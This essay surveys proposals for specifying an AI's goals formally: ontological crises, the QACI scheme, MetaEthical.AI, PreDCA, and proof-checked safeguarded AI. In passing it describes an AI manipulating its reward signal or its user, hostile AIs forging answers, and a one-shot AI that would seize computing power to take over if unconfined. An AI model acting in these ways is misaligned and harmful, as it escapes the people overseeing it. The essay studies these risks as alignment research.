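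*Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a forum post, asks what it would take to give a machine the goal "1 if I have coffee, 0 otherwise". The post compares defining coffee by the positions and properties of atoms to recognising cats by a formal definition of "cat" in terms of pixels. Someone would also have to decide whether coffee spilled on a shirt counts, and which atoms are "I". Asking for coffee in English doesn't avoid the problem, because the machine then needs the goal of turning English requests into formal goals and pursuing them, which is harder to write down than the first goal. Training by feedback may produce a machine that brings coffee, but then nobody has specified its goal in advance.

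Goals about formal systems are much easier to specify. The rules of Go determine which final positions are wins, so a programmer can write "win at Go" without mentioning atoms. For coffee, a designer could train a neural network to recognise it and use the network's output to define the symbol for coffee. The goal would then be exact, but anything the network mistakes for coffee would satisfy it.

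### When an agent's physics changes

In a well-known thought experiment, an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, which looks easier to formalize than a goal about coffee. In diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others. Suppose the programmers give the agent a world model whose basic objects are atoms, and write the goal as the number of carbon atoms with four such bonds. The agent later discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and replaces its model with a better one that has no basic object called "carbon atom". If the agent applies the old formula literally, it counts zero diamond in every possible future, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

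The obvious repair is to count any nucleus with six protons as carbon. Most of these nuclei have six neutrons, but a few have eight and slowly decay into nitrogen. The old model did not distinguish the two kinds, so the programmers never had to decide whether those with eight count. If the agent moves to quantum mechanics, it also has to decide what counts as a bond between particles that have no exact positions.

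De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's model of what exists. One way to avoid it is to define the goal over the agent's own observations, which keep their form when the model changes, as AIXI does with its reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a signal is only a proxy for those effects that the agent may try to manipulate.

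A designer could also keep correcting the agent's goal as its concepts change. Steven Byrnes describes a trade-off in doing this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The longer training shapes what a system wants, the more the system may learn to exploit flaws in the training signal. But if training stops early, the system has to extend its old concepts to new situations by itself, and can run into an ontological crisis.

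### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes translating the goal automatically. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places.

The method looks for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back. Each map can give probabilities instead of a single answer. If the maps are good, we should be able to translate a state from either model into the other, predict the result of an action there, translate back and get the right prediction. A simple search program found the map in the first two columns below. The last two columns give the translated values of two goals, de Blanc's own and a second one added here.

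| New place | Old place | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is one step left of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

We value a new place by averaging the values of the old places it maps to. This leaves de Blanc's goal unchanged but slightly blurs the second goal, because the middle of the longer corridor resembles two of the old places.

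The maps can't be perfect when the corridors have different lengths. Suppose the agent is at new place 3 and moves right. In the old model, it starts at place 2 or 3 and ends at place 3 or 4. Translating this back gives a probability of about 14% for new place 3, 36% for new place 4 and 50% for new place 5, although the agent certainly arrives at new place 4. The method penalizes each such error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is −log 0.36, or about 1.02. The search adjusts both maps to make the total penalty small over all places, actions and observations.

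De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search can also get stuck at inferior maps, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result.

A deeper weakness is that the maps depend only on the models' behavior, which may not reflect what the owner cares about. Suppose two vases look exactly alike, one on a shelf and one in a cupboard, and the robot can swap them. The owner wants the vase from her grandmother to be on the shelf. Swapping the vases' names throughout the old model changes none of its predictions. Two opposite maps therefore get the same total penalty, and one of them turns the owner's goal into keeping her grandmother's vase in the cupboard. Facts about the vases' history might distinguish the maps, but only if the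 models include them.

### A goal written entirely in mathematics

Orthogonal, a small non-profit based in Europe, which Tamsin Leake announced in *Orthogonal: a new agent foundations alignment organization*, takes a different approach. It aims to write a goal entirely in mathematics, such that even an agent with unlimited computing power would do good things by pursuing it. It also aims to build an AI with limited computing power that takes this goal as input and pursues it well enough.

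A formal goal can't contain a word like "coffee" unless somebody has defined it mathematically. It also can't list everything people want, because the list would probably be extremely long. Orthogonal's main candidate, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), therefore defines good actions indirectly, as those a particular person would endorse after a great deal of thought. It identifies that person through a computer file.

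Suppose the person is Ann. Before anyone starts the AI, her computer generates several gigabytes of random bits, and she looks at them straight away. They will look like noise, so she does nothing. If they had contained a readable question, she would have thought about it for up to a week and saved an answer. The mathematical goal refers to the answer she would have saved.

Leake and Persson give a full definition, which works roughly as follows:

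1. Consider every universe that a computer program could generate, with more weight for simpler ones.
2. Within each universe, look for Ann's file at every time, using every possible way of reading data from the state of the world.
3. Replace the file with a question of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros.
4. Run the altered universe forward and look for Ann's answer.
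5. Read the answer as a mathematical expression that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score.
6. Average the scores over all universes and all ways of finding the files, according to their weights.

The AI is to choose the action with the highest average score, so the result is a ranking of actions. Leake and Persson considered using a utility function over worlds instead but saw no benefit in it, since the AI only has to choose an action.

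The second and third steps use pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file. If the whole world were the eight bits 01101011 and the file were the last four, the first program would return 1011 and 0110. To replace the file with the question 0001, the second program would return 01100001. Running the first program on this new world must return 0001 as the file, so a program that ignores the world and always prints 1011 doesn't qualify.

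The file has to be long because short patterns turn up by chance. In a million random bits, a particular 20-bit pattern occurs about once on average, but a particular 1,000-bit pattern almost never occurs. The definition also gives more weight to pairs of programs that are short and fast, and to altered worlds that share most of their past with the original.

A week is a short time to work out what an AI should do, but Ann's answer can contain another call to the same procedure. She might pass her notes so far, as a question, to another version of herself, who starts the same week with them. A chain of 1,000 such weeks would give her about 19 years of thought. She could also send one question to many versions of herself at once, in case one of them had an accident.

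Leake, who explains the scheme in a dialogue between fictional characters, stresses that all of this happens before the AI starts. If the AI could ask Ann questions directly, it might manipulate her into giving an answer that made its job easy. In QACI, the first question is fixed and the answer is a mathematical fact, so nothing the AI does can change it.

### Acting on guesses

Nobody can calculate these scores, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity and the sums include all programs that always halt. Simulating even one universe would mean running it from its beginning until Ann is in her office, and then for another week in enough detail to produce her thoughts. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, calls the formula "highly uncomputable". It suggests that the AI approximate the formula with something like logical induction, which assigns probabilities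 to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

People make guesses of this kind too. Nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, but we can reasonably give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7. Leake's own example is guessing whether a boy in a particular room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. An exact answer might require the entire history of the universe, but anyone who knows the boy can make a good guess. Similarly, an AI could guess that Ann would prefer a readable report to an action that floods her office.

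*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that objections about computation are misplaced. A sufficiently advanced AI will form a good model of what people value anyway, because it needs one to predict their behavior. The formal goal only has to pick out those values, and the AI can find a shortcut to them once it understands what the formula means.

This is a good reply to the claim that the AI couldn't use the formula at all, but it doesn't show that the AI's guesses would be good enough. A powerful AI would search through many actions, and such searches favour actions whose scores the AI has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true score of 0.5, and the AI's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The action that looks best will seem to score about 0.82. An AI that understood its own errors could correct for this, but it would have to understand them even for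 actions unlike any that people have considered.

In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, a critic asks how the AI would avoid a catastrophic mistake before it was capable enough to understand its goal fully. The author replies that people make such mistakes largely because evolution rewarded overconfidence and self-deception, and that an AI would probably be more rational for its level of intelligence. The author is 60% confident of this and wouldn't stake the future on it. The critic answers that developers already penalise AI systems for saying things people dislike, which could teach them similar habits.

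### False and hostile matches

The procedure may find the wrong file, or the right file but a false answer. Leake separates accidental mismatches from hostile ones, in which intelligent beings, perhaps other AI systems, plant false answers to control the result. Accidental mismatches should matter less, because their scores are unrelated to each other and tend to cancel out.

For example, suppose Ann's true answers give action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.2. Accidental matches give both actions 0.5 on average, while hostile matches give A 0 and B 1.

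| Share of false matches | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, all accidental | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 40%, all hostile | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 45%, all hostile | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Hostile matches can decide the outcome without being a majority. Even if 99% of the matches were accidental, A would still lead by 0.007 if their errors cancelled exactly.

The definition has several defences. Each way of finding an answer counts only the matching moments closest after the question, because Ann is more likely to have written the answer then than an AI that appears later. Two more files, one made before the question and one after it, help identify the right universe. They might contain a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule that gives less influence to scoring functions that make threats.

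Another defence is a signature on each answer, a long string that a forger would have to reproduce. The signature has to be easy enough for Ann's computer to calculate but too hard for the AI to calculate by any method, including those only a superintelligence would find. Leake and Persson suggest using a calculation that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary ones. That restriction would be hard to enforce on an AI that is supposed to be much cleverer than its designers.

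Another worry about weighting universes is that some simple programs might generate universes whose inhabitants know that others are using this kind of weighting and try to influence the outcome. In *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* (2024), Leake treats this as a central problem for designing goals and suggests starting from the user's beliefs instead of from all programs. For example, Ann might state that she would repeat a text word for word with a probability of 0.9 if asked, and the AI would use such statements to predict her. Leake describes the mathematics as mostly "pseudomath", a sketch of principles that someone might later make precise.

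QACI also assumes something about what exists, namely that the universe is among those its programs can generate. It doesn't have to define coffee, diamonds or people, because a pattern of bits is the same whatever physics turns out to be. To allow for physics with continuous quantities, Leake proposes running each universe repeatedly with more and more digits of precision, so that some run is eventually indistinguishable from the real universe. When one of her characters asks whether the formula could be repaired if these assumptions were wrong, another replies that it depends on how they are wrong. QACI therefore still risks an ontological crisis, though the risk is smaller than for a formula about carbon atoms.

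### What other indirect goals point at

Leake thinks of QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky described it in English, so anyone using it as a formal goal must first specify how to find people in a world model and how to extrapolate what they want.

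June Ku's MetaEthical.AI tries to specify human values formally, starting from people's brains. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including everybody's brain. For each brain, it looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, describes its behaviour briefly and represents the person as reasonably rational. The algorithm includes the person's standards for judging their own preferences, which the proposal uses to work out what they would value on reflection. Requiring the algorithm to represent people as reasonably rational is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

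Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") defines the AI's goal by reference to whoever built the AI. As Leake describes it, the AI locates itself among the possible universes and looks for a strongly goal-directed thing that helped to cause it. Further tests are meant to ensure that this precursor is the human user, not a nearby fly or evolution. The AI then infers the precursor's utility function and maximises it.

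| Proposal | What it points at | What it has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want on reflection | People, and what counts as improving their judgement |
| MetaEthical.AI | The values and standards in people's brains | The algorithm that a brain carries out |
| PreDCA | The utility function of the AI's creator | Goal-directed agents and their causal influence |
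| QACI | What one person would write | Two computer files |

QACI has the least to identify, because a file is easier to define than an agent and nobody has to infer Ann's goals from her behaviour. The formula takes her goals from what she writes, so if she makes a mistake that she wouldn't discover in any number of weeks, the mistake becomes the goal. PreDCA could in principle infer what Ann really wanted even if her answer was mistaken, but only with the right assumptions about how she errs.

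### Whose answers count?

The critic of *The formal goal is a pointer* raises the cases of Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who went to prison for fraud. The critic argues that they either had bad values or had good values but made terrible mistakes, and that it is unclear how QACI would prevent either problem if such a person were in Ann's place. The author replies, again with 60% confidence, that almost everyone would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. The author accepts that if this is wrong, the choice of person is a huge problem, but is reassured that the likely candidates are AI safety researchers, who tend to be altruistic.

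The critic points out that people would have said the same of Bankman-Fried before his company collapsed. Someone's values may also depend on their circumstances, so a person who suddenly gains power over the future may want different things than they did in ordinary life. The critic would rather base the AI's goal on a social process that most people have good reason to trust than on any individual's reflection.

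Many versions of Ann can't replace many different people, because the versions would all share any blind spot she has. Three versions that each had a 10% chance of going wrong would all fail together only once in a thousand times if their errors were independent, but a shared blind spot makes joint failure more likely. In principle, the file could go to a committee with members from different countries. The formula would then depend on how the committee reaches decisions, and someone would still have to choose its members.

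QACI also leaves moral uncertainty to the people it consults. In Leake's dialogue, a character expects that a reasonable user would ask for a world in which people can reflect on their values and philosophy can continue, rather than for particular outcomes. This request fixes only a person's most basic standards and allows everything else to change. This is an attractive way to handle moral uncertainty, but only if the user actually asks for such a world.

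Another reply is that an advanced AI can handle moral uncertainty at least as well as people can, because weighing several theories is an ordinary part of maximising expected utility. The critic objects that some moral theories don't fit expected utility, and that there is no agreed way to weigh those that do. The formula requires a single score for every action, so Ann can't leave two actions uncompared. She could give a high score to consulting more people first, but that would only postpone the decision.

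### Building an AI that pursues the formula

Even a perfect formula would be useless without an AI that pursues it. The formulas that existing agents can take as instructions contain only a few symbols, which a labelling function connects to the world. No known method makes an AI pursue an arbitrary mathematically defined goal. One commenter defends QACI as a field of research that looks for a safe goal and leaves to others the problem of making an AI pursue it. Leake considers work on that problem too dangerous to publish, because it would also help people who want to build powerful agents with harmful goals.

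Leake's design is a "one-shot" AI, which reads the formula, returns one action and stops. The action might be a command for a computer to run, and Leake expects this action to build and start a better AI. The first AI would care only about its answer's score, not about the world around it. Leake says it would take over the world to get more computing power if it could, so its builders would have to make sure the answer was its only way of affecting anything.

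A reader of the dialogue objects that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the scheme to work. The reader would prefer a plan that starts with weak systems and makes them only as capable as necessary. Defenders of QACI reply that scoring actions helps, because a weaker system could return something modest, such as written advice for its designers. That advice would still depend on the system's guesses about Ann, which would be less accurate in a weaker system.

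Few people have worked on any of this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names only Leake and Persson under QACI, reports $55,000 in public funding for 2023 and 2024, and lists no critiques. It estimates that three people were working full-time on Kosoy's broader theoretical programme, with $123,000 in funding. The 2024 essay on the user's beliefs is at the top of the list of Leake's posts on the forum LessWrong, under the name carado. This suggests that public work on QACI has slowed or stopped, although Orthogonal said from the start that it would keep some of its research private.

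### World models that people can check

Other researchers accept that a formal goal has to refer to a world model, and want people to be able to read the model. This is the idea behind "guaranteed safe AI" and behind Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. As the 2024 review describes it, AI systems help build a detailed simulation of some part of the world, in a form people can understand. People then state which outcomes are unacceptable, and an AI that recommends an action has to supply a proof that the action avoids those outcomes in the simulation. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

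For the office robot, the model might include the positions of the vase and the furniture, the robot's speed and the chance that its wheels slip. The condition could be that the route has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking the vase. The checker examines only the proof, so the planner's goals and how it found the route don't matter. The condition only has to rule out what the owner wouldn't accept, so it is much shorter to write than a complete goal that describes everything she values.

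The guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Suppose the proof is correct, but there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important, such as a loose floorboard beside the vase. The overall risk to the vase could then be as high as about 2.1%, almost all of it from the possible omission. People can reduce this risk by checking the model against the real office, which is feasible for one room but much harder for an economy or a living cell.

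This approach leaves changes of ontology to people, whereas QACI is an attempt to find a formula that stays correct through every future discovery. When the designers of an audited model learn that it is wrong, they can replace it, rewrite the conditions in the new terms and check both again. A person decides, for example, whether carbon with eight neutrons counts as diamond. But the AI can use only the concepts its auditors understand, even if it has discovered better ones. The symbols in the model also have to mean what the auditors think they mean, and both the 2024 review and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* note that the approach requires a solution to the problem of ontology.

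It has attracted far more support than QACI. The 2024 review lists more than $10 million in public funding, and the 2025 review estimates that between 10 and 100 people work on it. At least two of the five recent results in the 2025 review concern software: a benchmark for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, and a set of tools for specifying what code should do. Software is the easiest place to begin because a program's variables and outputs are already formal objects. A goal such as protecting a vase is harder to formalize, because someone must also connect the term "vase" in the model to the physical object.
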